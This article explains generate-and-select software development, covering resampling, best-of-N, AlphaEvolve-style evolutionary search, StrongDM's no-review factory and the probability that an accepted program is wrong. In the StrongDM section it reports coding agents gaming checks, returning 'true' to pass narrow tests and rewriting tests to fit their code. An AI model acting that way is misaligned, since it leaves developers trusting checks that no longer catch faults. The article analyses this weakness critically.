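# Generate-and-select software development and the loss of human understanding of code

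## How generate-and-select development works

In generate-and-select development, AI systems write several versions of a program, an automatic check evaluates them, and the developer keeps the version with the best results. The AI systems are coding agents, which are language models that use a computer to read, write and run code over many steps to finish a task. Each version is called a candidate. The check accepts, rejects or ranks candidates, and it may be a set of tests, a benchmark score, a second AI model or a proof checker.

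Programmers have always tried things and kept what worked, but until recently each attempt took a person hours or days. An agent can now produce an attempt for little money, while reading the result carefully still takes a person a long time. This gives engineers a reason to use the check to choose among candidates and to read only the winner, or nothing at all. The selected program will then tend to be good in the ways the check measures. The check often doesn't measure security, ease of later change or people's understanding of the system, and much of the dispute over the practice is about what happens to these.

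### A small task from start to finish

Suppose a web shop needs a function that spreads a discount over the items in a basket. The developer writes a specification, which states what the function must do. It must divide the discount in proportion to the prices, in whole cents, so that the parts add up exactly to the discount and no price falls below zero. She also has a test suite of five tests. Each test is a short program that runs the code on one chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. She gives the specification to three agents, each with its own copy of the shop's code.

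The first agent's program rounds every share to the nearest cent. With a discount of 1.00 on three equal items, it takes 33 cents off each, which adds up to only 0.99, and fails a test. The second program rounds every share down and takes the leftover cents off the last item. The third also rounds down, but assigns the leftover cents one at a time to the items that lost most in the rounding. The second and third programs pass all five tests. The second runs slightly faster, so a script merges it into the shop's code and deletes the other two.

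A month later, a customer's basket holds three items at 10.00 each, followed by a free gift. The program splits a 1.00 discount into shares of 33, 33, 33 and 0 cents and takes the leftover cent off the gift, so the shop charges minus one cent for it. None of the five tests included a free item. The merged program was a false positive, meaning a wrong candidate that the check accepts. Its fault was a latent defect, one that no observed run had yet revealed. The deleted third program handles this basket correctly, but the five tests could not distinguish it from the merged program.

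In a conventional team, the change would have gone through a pull request, a proposal to merge new code that shows colleagues the added and removed lines (the diff) next to the test results. In code review, a colleague reads the diff and approves it or asks for changes. A reviewer might have asked what happens when the last item costs nothing, but could just as easily have missed the problem. Review would also have taught a second person how the shop splits discounts and made the author explain why the odd cents go where they go, in a note that stayed attached to the change. Reviewers also noticed when somebody had rewritten a function that already existed elsewhere in the code. In the run above, nobody learned anything about discounts, and the developer may not know that two different rounding rules passed her tests.

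Real systems follow the same loop but differ in how they produce candidates and how much information the selector has.

### Resampling until the tests pass

The simplest selector stops at the first candidate that passes. When a candidate fails, the agent can repair it, using the error messages to edit the code before running the tests again. Alternatively, the developer can discard it and start fresh. Repeating this until a new candidate passes is resampling in the strict sense. In a repair loop, each new version is partly a response to the particular tests that the previous one failed, while a fresh attempt carries nothing over from earlier candidates.

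Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, routinely repairs its own code. According to *How OpenAI Codex Works*, by the newsletter writer theaiengineer, Codex loads the customer's code into an isolated environment, edits it and reruns the tests until they pass, then returns a pull request with a log of every command. The developer can leave instructions in a text file, including which commands run the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* advises customers that agents do best with "reliable testing setups". This is sensible advice, because the process relies on the tests to catch errors. If the tests check too little, Codex stops early and the work looks finished when it may not be.

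*Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (Vaughan, 2026) offers developers a short script for merging code without human review. The script commits an attempt once it passes the integration tests, which run several parts of a system together, and stops with an error if no attempt passes. It selects only on whether an attempt passes or fails, and never compares two passing programs. Its commit message names the method but omits the number of attempts that failed first, although that number affects how much weight a pass deserves.

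Vaughan also describes a less automated use of the same tool. A developer queues several tasks before morning coffee and asks for two attempts at each. Tests narrow the options, and the developer then chooses between the resulting pull requests.

### Best-of-N

In best-of-N, agents generate N candidates and the system keeps the one that the check ranks highest. Because the check has to rank candidates, it must measure more than whether each one passes.

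A well-documented example is the system that Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *CodeMonkeys*, built at Stanford and Oxford. They tried it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problem reports from popular Python projects that human annotators had confirmed to be solvable. For each report the system must edit the project's code, and the project's own test suite decides whether the edit resolves the problem. The candidates are made and chosen in four steps:

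1. A cheap model reads every Python file in the project outside the test folders, about 2.9 million tokens (word fragments) per problem on average, and flags the relevant ones. A stronger model ranks them, and the best-ranked files go into the prompt.
2. Ten independent runs begin. In each, a model first writes a script that reproduces the problem on the unchanged code. It then drafts an edit, runs the script with and without the edit, and revises both, for up to eight rounds at each stage.
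3. The system runs all ten scripts on all ten edits and keeps the three edits that pass the most scripts. Shorter diffs win ties.
4. A model receives the problem report, the relevant code and the three diffs. It may write further tests to tell the three apart, gets the output of each test on each edit, and names a winner.

The second step lets the model revise its script along with its edit because a script the model has refined only against broken code may keep reporting an error after a correct repair. However, the candidate and part of its check then come from the same run and can share one misreading of the report. Pooling the scripts of all ten runs reduces the effect of a mistake made in one run, but it does much less against a mistake the model makes every time.

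The benchmark evaluates candidates independently of the selection method, so Ehrlich and colleagues could measure how well each method chose from the same ten candidates.

| How the system chose among its ten edits | Problems resolved |
|---|---|
| At random | 45.8% |
| A model compared all ten | 52.0% |
| Most scripts passed | 53.0% |
| A model compared the top three | 55.6% |
| A model compared the top three and could write new tests | 57.4% |
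| Perfect choice | 69.8% |

The best selection method achieved about half of the possible improvement over random choice. On roughly one problem in eight, the pool contained a correct edit but the system submitted a wrong one. The researchers then combined their selected edits with those of the four leading systems on the benchmark. The combined pool contained a correct edit for more of the problems, 80.8%, but choosing well from it was harder. Random choice solved 60.9% of the problems and the researchers' selector solved 66.2%, only about a quarter of the possible gain. The experiment cost about $2,300, of which nearly 60% was spent on writing edits and under 6% on selecting among them.

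These scores come from a late-2024 model and are weak evidence of what agents can solve today. But the gap between producing a right answer and recognising it comes from the design, and a stronger generator alone does not close it. The selector in the fourth step, which reads the full text of three diffs, is a model rather than a person.

Commercial tools offer a simpler form of best-of-N. OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, the manual for the command-line version of Codex, lists an option to request between one and four attempts at a cloud task. The default is one, according to OpenAI's *Command line options*. The customer chooses among the attempts. OpenAI's launch announcement, which a user copied into the forum thread *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, told customers that they could "pick the best approach". Vaughan (2026), in *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem*,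 confirms that the choice remains manual and shows the commands for displaying each attempt's diff. He also warns that attempts by one model tend to resemble each other, and sets up three models from different companies to get more varied attempts.

Customers decide what to examine before choosing a version. One engineer may read four diffs line by line, which is four times as much reading as an ordinary review. Another may run four versions of a web page and keep the one that looks right. OpenAI also offers a review command that falls between these approaches, in which a separate agent reads a diff and lists its most serious problems in order of priority.

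### Evolutionary search

Best-of-N throws its losers away, while evolutionary search keeps some of them as raw material. The best-known system of this type is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May 2025 and recommended for fields where a program can measure progress clearly, such as mathematics and computer science. In July 2026 the company opened it to all customers of its cloud service. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, explain that a customer supplies two things. One is a seed program, with marks around the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The other is an evaluator, a script that compiles, tests and scores whatever comes back. From there the system runs by itself:

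1. It draws an earlier program, the parent, from a database of scored programs and puts it into a prompt.
2. A language model proposes a change, and the system applies the change to the parent to get a child.
3. The evaluator runs the child and gives it one or more numbers.
4. The child goes into the database with its score, and the cycle starts again.

*ThetaEvolve* (2025) explains that when the database is full, the system ranks the programs by score or by diversity and deletes some. Ranking by score alone would soon fill the database with near-copies of one early success. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) names two of the techniques that AlphaEvolve borrows from evolutionary computing to prevent this. In the island model, several populations develop separately and occasionally exchange members. MAP-Elites divides the database into a grid, with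 axes such as program length and complexity, and keeps the highest-scoring program in each square, so a short, plain program and a long, tangled one can both survive. This protects variety during the search, but the plain program has no advantage at the end, when the customer takes the program with the highest score, unless somebody has written the evaluator to reward simplicity.

Most of the human thought goes into writing the evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the evaluator as a deterministic piece of code that runs a program and turns its performance into a number.

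The same program always gets the same score, and anything the script leaves out has no effect on the ranking. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months refining their experiments because hidden constraints became clear only after the first results. In an example from Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, data scientists at the Dutch retailer Coolblue wanted better demand forecasts. Their score combined accuracy over seven days and over 28 days with a strict penalty for forecasting too little, since the shop needs enough stock. Without that penalty, the ranking would not have favoured programs that avoid empty shelves. After about 200 iterations, the forecast error had fallen by more than 5%.

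Google uses AlphaEvolve on its own infrastructure. Google Cloud lists early results that include a scheduling method that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources and a 23% speed-up of an important routine in training its Gemini models. By May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) also reported a 20% cut in the extra writing that the Spanner database does for each storage request, and rules for managing cache memory that were found in two days, when similar work had previously taken people months. AlphaEvolve also proposed a circuit for Google's next AI chip that the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it was built directly into the chip. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used the system to explore nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks, about one every five minutes, and doubled the speed of one of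 its largest training pipelines, with what its engineers described as "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried".

These are success stories from the seller and its customers, and they leave out the searches that failed. They do show that nobody reads 6,000 programs, but whether anyone reads the final one varies. Dmitrii Batkovich of JetBrains, which makes programming tools, says in the same collection that engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision", and the quantum computing company qBraid valued its result partly because its staff could read and understand it. People can therefore still read the result of an evolutionary search carefully, as long as it is a single program of readable size.

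Some teams use a wider range of checks instead. *CodeEvolve* (Singh, 2026) applied evolutionary search to a large business codebase in Java. Each candidate had to build, pass unit tests (tests of single functions), and go through speed measurements, static analysis (which looks for suspicious patterns without running the code) and review by a language model. Seven slow functions became about 15 times faster on average. These checks cover the program's text as well as its behaviour, though again no person has to read the code.

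### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM, a company whose software controls who can use which computer systems, has gone furthest in removing people from the process. In February 2026, its co-founder published two rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026). One forbids people to write code, and the other forbids them to review it. A team of three had worked this way since July 2025. People write specifications and scenarios, and agents repeatedly write and run code until the results are satisfactory. The candidates are mostly successive versions of one program rather than alternatives compared side by side.

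At first, McCarthy and his colleagues used no tests, and their agents did not get far. When the team added tests, the agents took shortcuts. An agent can pass a narrow test with a function that always returns "true", and an agent that can edit the test can rewrite it to suit the code. The team replaced the tests with scenarios, each describing what a user wants to do from beginning to end, and often stores them outside the codebase. The team compares this to held-out data in machine learning. A held-out test is one that the agent writing the code cannot see.

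Much of StrongDM's software itself contains AI agents, so it can handle the same request differently each time. The team therefore has a language model judge what fraction of all runs through the scenarios would probably satisfy the user, and calls this fraction "satisfaction". Because satisfaction is an estimate rather than the pass or fail of a test suite, the team must decide how high it needs to be.

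To run scenarios in bulk, the team needed the outside services that its software controls, including Okta for login, Slack for chat and Google Drive. Real services limit requests and react badly to deliberate failures, so the agents built replicas. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, understood the method as giving the agents a service's public documentation and having them write an imitation. One of the builders added that he aimed for full compatibility with the services' popular client libraries, the ready-made code that other programs use to communicate with the services. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the replicas.

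The selector has a record of how the software behaved in a simulated environment and a model's judgement of that behaviour. No one reads the code at any stage. A fault can pass if no scenario touches it, if the judging model is too lenient, or if a replica differs from the real service in a relevant way. Agents also built the replicas, so some of the code used for checking is itself unread. How well held-out scenarios protect against faults has to be measured, and McCarthy's account gives no defect counts.

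Willison, a software developer who saw the factory at work in October 2025, was impressed by the replicas but found security software "the last thing you would expect" a team to build from unreviewed code. He also balked at the cost, since McCarthy advises spending at least 1,000 dollars a day per engineer on AI use, which Willison puts at 20,000 dollars a month. The team's public repository for Attractor, the agent at the centre of the factory, contains three specification documents and no code. Anyone who wants the program is expected to have a coding agent write it from those documents.

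### How far the practice has spread

AI authorship of code is easy to document, at least at the companies that sell the agents. When Anthropic launched its agent Claude Code in February 2025, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged into production. By May 2026 the share was above 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder points out that a higher figure reported at the time, above 90%, was an estimate by the company's leadership that included scripts and experiments. Anthropic applied to list its shares in October 2026 with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Citing the prospectus, Montoro (2026) reports in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much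 code per day as in 2024.

The second number is hard to interpret. The company had earlier given a factor of eight for the second quarter of 2026. Either output per engineer rose more than fivefold in about three months, or the two figures count different things. Montoro notes that Anthropic does not define a contribution. Volume is also a poor measure of useful work. When the factor was eight, the median respondent in a poll of 130 research staff estimated that output had risen by a factor of about four.

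Google DeepMind described its own position more cautiously in October 2026. It said that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Outside the laboratories, the share of projects on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, with signs of coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, Anthropic found.

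None of these figures shows how much code people accept without reading it. An engineer can read every line that an agent writes, and many do. Steering, in Google DeepMind's sense, may mean reviewing the code closely or just typing the request. The pace of work gives some indication. In January 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic told his followers that he had shipped 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude (Fortune, 2026). Over a ten-hour day, 27 pull requests leave about 22 minutes for each, including the time to give instructions. That is enough time to read a small change but not to study a large one, and Cherny did not say how large the changes were or who reviewed them.

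How often developers select among several candidates is even harder to measure. Codex makes a single attempt unless the customer requests more, and OpenAI's manuals do not include figures on how many customers do. Such agents normally run repair loops until the tests pass, so this weakest form of selection is probably very common and the more elaborate forms are probably rare.

The firm evidence for code that people don't read comes from teams describing their own rules, including StrongDM and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (February 2026) describes an internal product whose engineers wrote no code by hand. Agents produced about a million lines in five months, in some 1,500 pull requests. Human review was optional, and over time the team handed nearly all reviewing to other agents. Both teams were small and reported on their own work.

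## The probability that an accepted program is wrong

A developer who merges a program without reading it relies on the check to reject the wrong ones. The share of merged programs that are wrong depends both on how often the check accepts a wrong program and on how often the agent solves the task. If the check accepts one wrong program in ten, that share can be far higher than one in ten.

### The formula

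Suppose that each attempt at a task produces a correct program with probability p. Correct programs always pass the check, and wrong programs pass with probability f. The check can then accept a program in two ways. With probability p, the program is correct and passes. With probability (1 − p)f, it is wrong and passes anyway. The probability that an accepted program is correct is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

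For example, an agent might solve an easy task on 30% of its attempts and a hard task on 2%, with a check that accepts every correct program and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.10). In 1,000 attempts at the easy task, the agent writes 300 correct programs and 700 wrong ones. The check accepts the 300 correct programs and 70 wrong ones, so 19% of the 370 accepted programs are wrong. In 1,000 attempts at the hard task, the agent writes 20 correct programs and 980 wrong ones. The check accepts the 20 correct programs and 98 wrong ones, so 83% of the 118 accepted programs are wrong, although the agent and the quality of the check are the same.

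A pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 1/f, which is ten in this example. The odds rise from 3:7 to 30:7 on the easy task, and from 2:98 to still only 20:98 on the hard task. For 95% of accepted programs to be correct, the check could let through at most one in 44 wrong programs on the easy task and one in about 930 on the hard task.

Making more attempts at a single task does not change these numbers. If the agent starts afresh after each failure, every attempt has the same p and the same f, so the first program to pass on the hard task has a 17% chance of being correct, however many attempts came before it. Extra attempts only raise the chance that some program passes, from 12% with one attempt to 99.8% with 50. Fifty attempts at the hard task would also produce at least one correct program 64% of the time, but resampling stops at the first pass, which is usually a wrong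 program because wrong programs that pass are about five times as common as correct ones.

The formula is a simplification. In a repair loop, p and f can both rise from one attempt to the next, because error messages help the agent to correct the program but also to fit a wrong program to the tests. If a model keeps making the same mistake and the tests miss it, f for that task is close to 1. A check that ranks candidates by a noisy score, instead of accepting or rejecting them, adds another source of error.

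### More attempts over many tasks

Now suppose the developer has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks and limits the number of attempts at each task. The agent stops at the first attempt that passes, or gives up when it reaches the limit.

| Attempts allowed | Correct programs accepted per task | Wrong programs accepted per task | Tasks with nothing accepted | Wrong share of accepted code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
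| 1 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 76% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 32% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 15% | 46% |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.1% | 51% |

Going from one attempt to 50 triples the number of correct programs and multiplies the number of wrong ones by six. The share of accepted programs that are wrong rises because a larger proportion come from hard tasks. With one attempt, three quarters of the accepted programs come from easy tasks, where a pass is fairly reliable. With 50 attempts, the agent gets a program accepted on nearly every task, so half of the accepted programs come from hard tasks. Most of the benefit comes from the first ten attempts. The last 40 add 0.03 correct programs per task and 0.12 wrong ones.

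The check still helps, because a developer who merged the agent's first attempt at every task without testing would merge wrong code 84% of the time. But resampling removes most of the visible failures. With a limit of one attempt, three tasks in four go back to the developer unsolved, and she can look at them herself, whereas hardly any go back with a limit of 50.

### Failed attempts as evidence

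The developer rarely knows which tasks are hard for the agent, but the number of failures gives her some idea. In the example, a program that passes on the first attempt has a 66% chance of being correct. The chance falls to 46% if it passes on the fifth attempt and to 17% if it passes on the 50th. The agent fails four times in a row on 16% of easy tasks and 61% of hard ones, so by the fifth attempt the odds are nearly four to one that the task is hard, and by the 50th this is practically certain.

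Two programs with identical test results can deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on how many attempts the agent discarded before each one. Counting the discarded attempts takes almost no effort.

The developer can also use the count to decide when to stop. Suppose a correct program is worth one unit and a wrong one does one unit of harm. Another attempt is then worth making only if a program that passes is more likely to be right than wrong. In the example, a program that passes on the fourth attempt has a 51% chance of being correct, so the best limit is four attempts, even if attempts are free. If a wrong program does two units of harm, a program that passes must have more than a two-thirds chance of being correct. Even a pass on the first attempt falls just short of that, so the developer is better off not using this agent and this check on such a mix of tasks.

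Earlier failures can also make an accepted program more likely to be correct, because test suites differ in strictness. For example, an agent might have a 10% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while half of the test suites accept 1% of wrong programs and the other half accept 50%. A program accepted on the first attempt would then be correct 30% of the time, compared with 91% for one accepted on the tenth, because a lax test suite would almost certainly have accepted an earlier attempt. Measurements are needed to determine which effect is stronger in real software.

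### Early experiments with repeated sampling

Some of the early enthusiasm for resampling came from *Large Language Monkeys* by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024). They gave an open model 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of problem reports similar to SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. With five attempts, the open model also solved more problems than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with one attempt in the same software framework, for under a third of the price.

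Brown and colleagues distinguished coverage, the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct, from precision, the ability to identify the correct candidates. On SWE-bench Lite, however, they used the project's own tests both to select candidates and to grade them, so every wrong candidate that passed counted as a solution. Using this method, the developer in the worked example would report that 50 attempts solve 99.9% of her tasks, when she has correct programs for 49%.

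The researchers knew the correct answers to a set of mathematical word problems, but the selection methods did not use them. Increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9% to 98.4%. With the same increase, the share of correct final answers chosen by voting or by another model's scores rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

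The same experiments cast doubt on the assumption that correct programs always pass. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests gave different results when run twice on the same code. For 35 of 122 problems in CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, some of the solutions that the collection listed as correct failed the tests.

Rejecting correct programs wastes attempts and also makes an accepted program more likely to be wrong, because each rejection gives a wrong program another chance to pass first. If the check in the worked example rejected half of all correct programs, an accepted program on the hard task would be correct 9% of the time instead of 17%. Unstable tests increase the risk further when an agent reruns them on the same program until they pass. A wrong program that passes half the time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five runs.

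### Measuring the limits of resampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used tasks from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises with a few tests each. Other researchers had added many more tests to both, creating HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Stroebl and colleagues counted a program as accepted if it passed the original tests, and as correct if it also passed the added ones. They collected at least 200 programs per model for each HumanEval+ task and 50 for each MBPP+ task, using models that ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o.

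The weaker a model was, the more often its accepted programs were wrong, and the relationship was close to linear on both collections. Even with unlimited attempts, resampling cannot raise a model's accuracy above the share of its accepted programs that are correct. For many of the weaker models, that share was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt. The researchers speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that happen to pass the tests. The formula gives a simpler reason that would apply even if this is wrong. A weaker model has a lower p, so even if its wrong programs pass no more often than a stronger model's, they make up a larger share of its accepted programs.

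Much of the effect came from exercises with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks in the analysis, and on 128 of 321 in MBPP+, more than one accepted program in ten was wrong. The researchers also read ten false positives. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but cut off everything after the decimal point, which the original tests missed because they used only whole numbers. Another was supposed to sort number words but dropped repeated ones. These faults are easy to see once somebody looks for them. In other cases the specification didn't say what should happen, for instance with an empty list, and the additional tests required a particular result that the program's writer could not have known, so some of the measured errors are matters of interpretation.

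To find the best limit on the number of attempts, Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for each correct program and subtracted between zero and eight points for each wrong one. They averaged the scores over 1,000 random orderings of their 200 programs per task. When wrong programs lost points, the best limit was often below ten attempts, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. With a four-point penalty, it was five or fewer for all four models in this comparison, and with high enough penalties it was zero.

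The cause was the same as in the worked example. Most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model, and the agents' late passes came mostly from hard ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, the researchers estimated success rates of 87% on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones, and that a quarter of wrong programs passed. With these figures, the formula gives a 96% chance that an accepted program is correct on an easy task and a 37% chance on a hard one.

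The results varied more between models than this suggests. For Llama 3.1 70B, the error rate among accepted programs rose steeply with the number of attempts. For other model families it rose slowly, and the best limit on attempts was much higher when errors carried a small penalty. The researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference. Differences in the strictness of the tests could play a part, since they work against the effect of difficulty, but the experiment did not separate the two. Programs that passed on later attempts were not more trustworthy overall for any of the models.

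False positives were also less readable. In a separate run, the researchers asked models to follow a naming convention, keep lines and functions short, or comment each line. Programs that passed only the original tests broke these instructions more often than correct programs did, for every model and every instruction. This suggests that selecting for correctness also selects somewhat for readability. However, the measures are crude, and hard tasks may cause both the errors and the messier code.

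The models in this experiment are old, and today's agents solve almost all such exercises on the first attempt, so the error rates do not apply to current tools. The ceiling still applies when a strong agent works on tasks it seldom gets right and the tests are incomplete.

### When better selection cannot help

Stroebl and colleagues relied on tests that people had written, but coding agents often write their own. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (October 2026), Galanti, Susskind and Malach examined where relying on such tests goes wrong. They had a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, generate up to 500 programs and a set of tests for each task. A selection method called CodeT then grouped programs that passed the same tests and chose one program. They used held-out tests to check whether that program was correct.

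A wrong choice can have three causes. If none of the 500 programs is correct, generation has failed. If a correct program exists but gets the same test results as a wrong one, the tests have failed, because no method can use those results to tell the two apart. If the results differ but the method still chooses the wrong program, selection has failed. The table divides all tasks in this way, using figures derived from those in Galanti and colleagues. LiveCodeBench consists of recent contest problems, and BigCodeBench consists of tasks that combine many software libraries.

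| Tasks | Correct choice | Selection failed | Tests failed | Generation failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 7.0% | 18.6% | 19.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 7.7% | 8.9% | 57.1% |

On 57% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, one small model did not produce a single correct program in 500 attempts. Any program the check accepts from those attempts is wrong, and if wrong programs have any real chance of passing, a developer who keeps resampling will eventually accept one. Stronger models solve many more of these problems, but any agent has tasks it cannot solve, and on those the best result the developer can hope for is a visible failure.

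The weakness was different on BigCodeBench, where the pool for nearly a fifth of the tasks contained a correct program that got the same test results as a wrong one. On two other benchmarks, MBPP+ and HumanEval+, the share of correct choices changed by only 0.5 and 1.2 percentage points when a model more than four times as large wrote the tests. The researchers concluded that the tests left out the behaviour that would have exposed the wrong programs.

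The same study contains the best recent argument for resampling. When the developer already had some reliable tests, the small model with eight attempts matched the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with one attempt on MBPP+ and beat it on the other three collections. On BigCodeBench it scored 62.7% against 56.6%. This is consistent with the ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues found, because the ceiling only matters if the larger model's accuracy lies above it, and these two models were close enough in ability for the smaller one to catch up. An even smaller model from the same family, with 3 billion parameters, still trailed on two of the four collections after eight attempts.

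Galanti and colleagues counted correct programs and subtracted nothing for wrong ones, and their system always returned a program, even when none had passed the tests. This is a reasonable way to measure ability, but we can infer little from it about a developer who could have left the task unsolved.

### Failures too rare for the tests to find

A wrong program's chance of passing depends on how often it fails, although the worked example sets that chance at 10% for every wrong program. A program that fails on half of all inputs passes five random tests only 3% of the time, while one that fails on one input in 10,000 passes 1,000 random tests 90% of the time. In the second case f is about 0.9, so passing the tests hardly changes the odds that the program is free of the defect.

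If a program fails with probability q on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 1 in 10,000, this chance falls to 5% after 29,956 runs. About 30,000 clean runs therefore give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, in the sense that a program with a higher failure rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the number of clean runs needed for 95% confidence is three divided by the failure rate to be ruled out. By the same rule, the 500 failed attempts at a LiveCodeBench task are consistent with the model solving the task on up to 0.6% of its attempts.

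Keeping the best of several candidates undermines this calculation. Suppose an agent writes 50 programs that each fail on average once in 10,000 runs, and the developer tests each program on its own set of 30,000 random runs. Each program has a 5% chance of passing all its runs, so the chance that at least one does is 92%. If she keeps that program and reports only its results, she will claim 95% confidence in a failure rate lower than the program's true one.

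Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied the same statistics to aircraft and other systems on which lives depend. The usual requirement was a failure probability of around one in a billion for a flight of several hours. For a ten-hour flight, this means an average of 10 billion hours between failures. One copy of the software would have to run for over a million years before its first failure could be expected, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would have to run for 114 years.

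Most business software needs far less than this, and its tests are often quick. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing would be enough for a system that handles one input a month, if each test took a tenth of a second. Running a small function 30,000 times is easy, but checking whether each answer is right is harder.

A long run without failures is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, and nothing else is known about it, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without one. Anyone who wants more confidence needs other grounds, such as a good reason to think that the program is simple enough to be free of faults.

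A good record with earlier programs is one such reason, but it justifies only limited confidence. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the developer had no prior opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this rule, an agent whose last 18 programs were all free of defects has a 95% chance that its next one will be too. The rule also assumes that the new task is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that similarity for software.

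Rare faults accumulate because testing and repair remove the faults that show up often and leave the rest. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. One such fault is harmless to a single user, but a program with many of them, running on many machines, will fail regularly and in a different way each time.

### When use differs from testing

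All these figures assume that the test inputs are a fair sample of the inputs the program will receive in use. The web shop's discount function fails when a basket ends with a free gift and there is a cent left over. If one order in 100,000 meets both conditions, the function will pass a test on 30,000 past orders about three times in four. Suppose that in December the shop adds a gift to every large basket, and one order in 20 now meets both conditions. The failure rate is then 5,000 times higher, although the program hasn't changed. Attackers also raise the failure rate, because they look for inputs that make the program fail.

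The assumption that runs are independent can also fail. Tests often restart the program each time, but in use it may run for weeks. A fault that slowly fills the memory or corrupts stored data appears only after many inputs, so the chance of failure per run grows with time, and short runs will miss the fault however many there are.

Testing also depends on judging each result correctly. By the time Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier article in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, cheaper computers had made much longer tests feasible. This shifted the doubt from the length of testing to other questions, such as whether the test equipment and the means of judging outputs could be trusted. StrongDM could complete 30,000 scenario runs in less than a day, but if its judging model overlooks a kind of failure, even a million runs would not reveal it.

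Finally, the evidence applies only to the version of the program that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. In their view, testing could restore confidence only if the repaired version ran for a long time without failure. A program that an agent edits several times a day never builds up such a record unless the team repeats the whole series of runs after each edit, on inputs that resemble the program's current use.

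## What selection rewards, ignores and penalises

In the probability argument, a program is either right or wrong. Programs also differ in speed, length, security and how easily a person can follow them. Choosing among candidates can improve some of these properties while leaving others unchanged or making them worse.

### Three groups of properties

The web shop's discount function contains an example of each outcome. The totals became more exact because the tests rejected the candidate that lost a cent. A comment explaining where the odd cents go would have changed neither the test results nor the speed, so the merged program is as likely to have one as any other program the agents write. The program that could handle a free gift was slightly slower, so the script deleted it, and the treatment of the odd cents became less careful.

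In general, selection improves the properties that the check measures and any that correlate with them. Properties unrelated to the score stay as the agent happens to produce them, and properties get worse if improving them lowers the score or increases running time.

The size of the effect depends on r, the correlation between the property and the score among the candidates. If scores follow a bell curve and the relationship is roughly linear, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates will on average be 2.5 × r standard deviations above the mean on that property, where the standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their mean. The winner is then half a standard deviation better than average if r is 0.2, average if r is zero, and half a standard deviation worse if r is −0.2.

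Selection worsens an unmeasured property when higher-scoring candidates tend to be worse in that respect. If the property is unrelated to the score, the winner will on average be no better or worse than the other candidates, which may still be bad. For example, if one in 20 of an agent's programs has a security flaw that doesn't affect the score, the winner has a one in 20 chance of containing it, whether the developer chose from two candidates or 2,000. A property can also get worse without being selected against, for instance when every round of edits adds a little more code.

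Selection can produce large gains in properties it does not measure, but the size of those gains is hard to predict. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code. Each new version attempts a set of programming problems, and higher-scoring versions are more likely to become the starting point for further changes. After 80 rounds of selection on SWE-bench, the share of its problems solved had risen from 20% to 50%. The best version also solved 28.9% of the problems in Polyglot, a multi-language benchmark not used in the selection, while the original agent solved 14.2%. Selecting on Polyglot instead raised the Polyglot score to 30.7%, but the SWE-bench score rose only from 20% to 24.5%.

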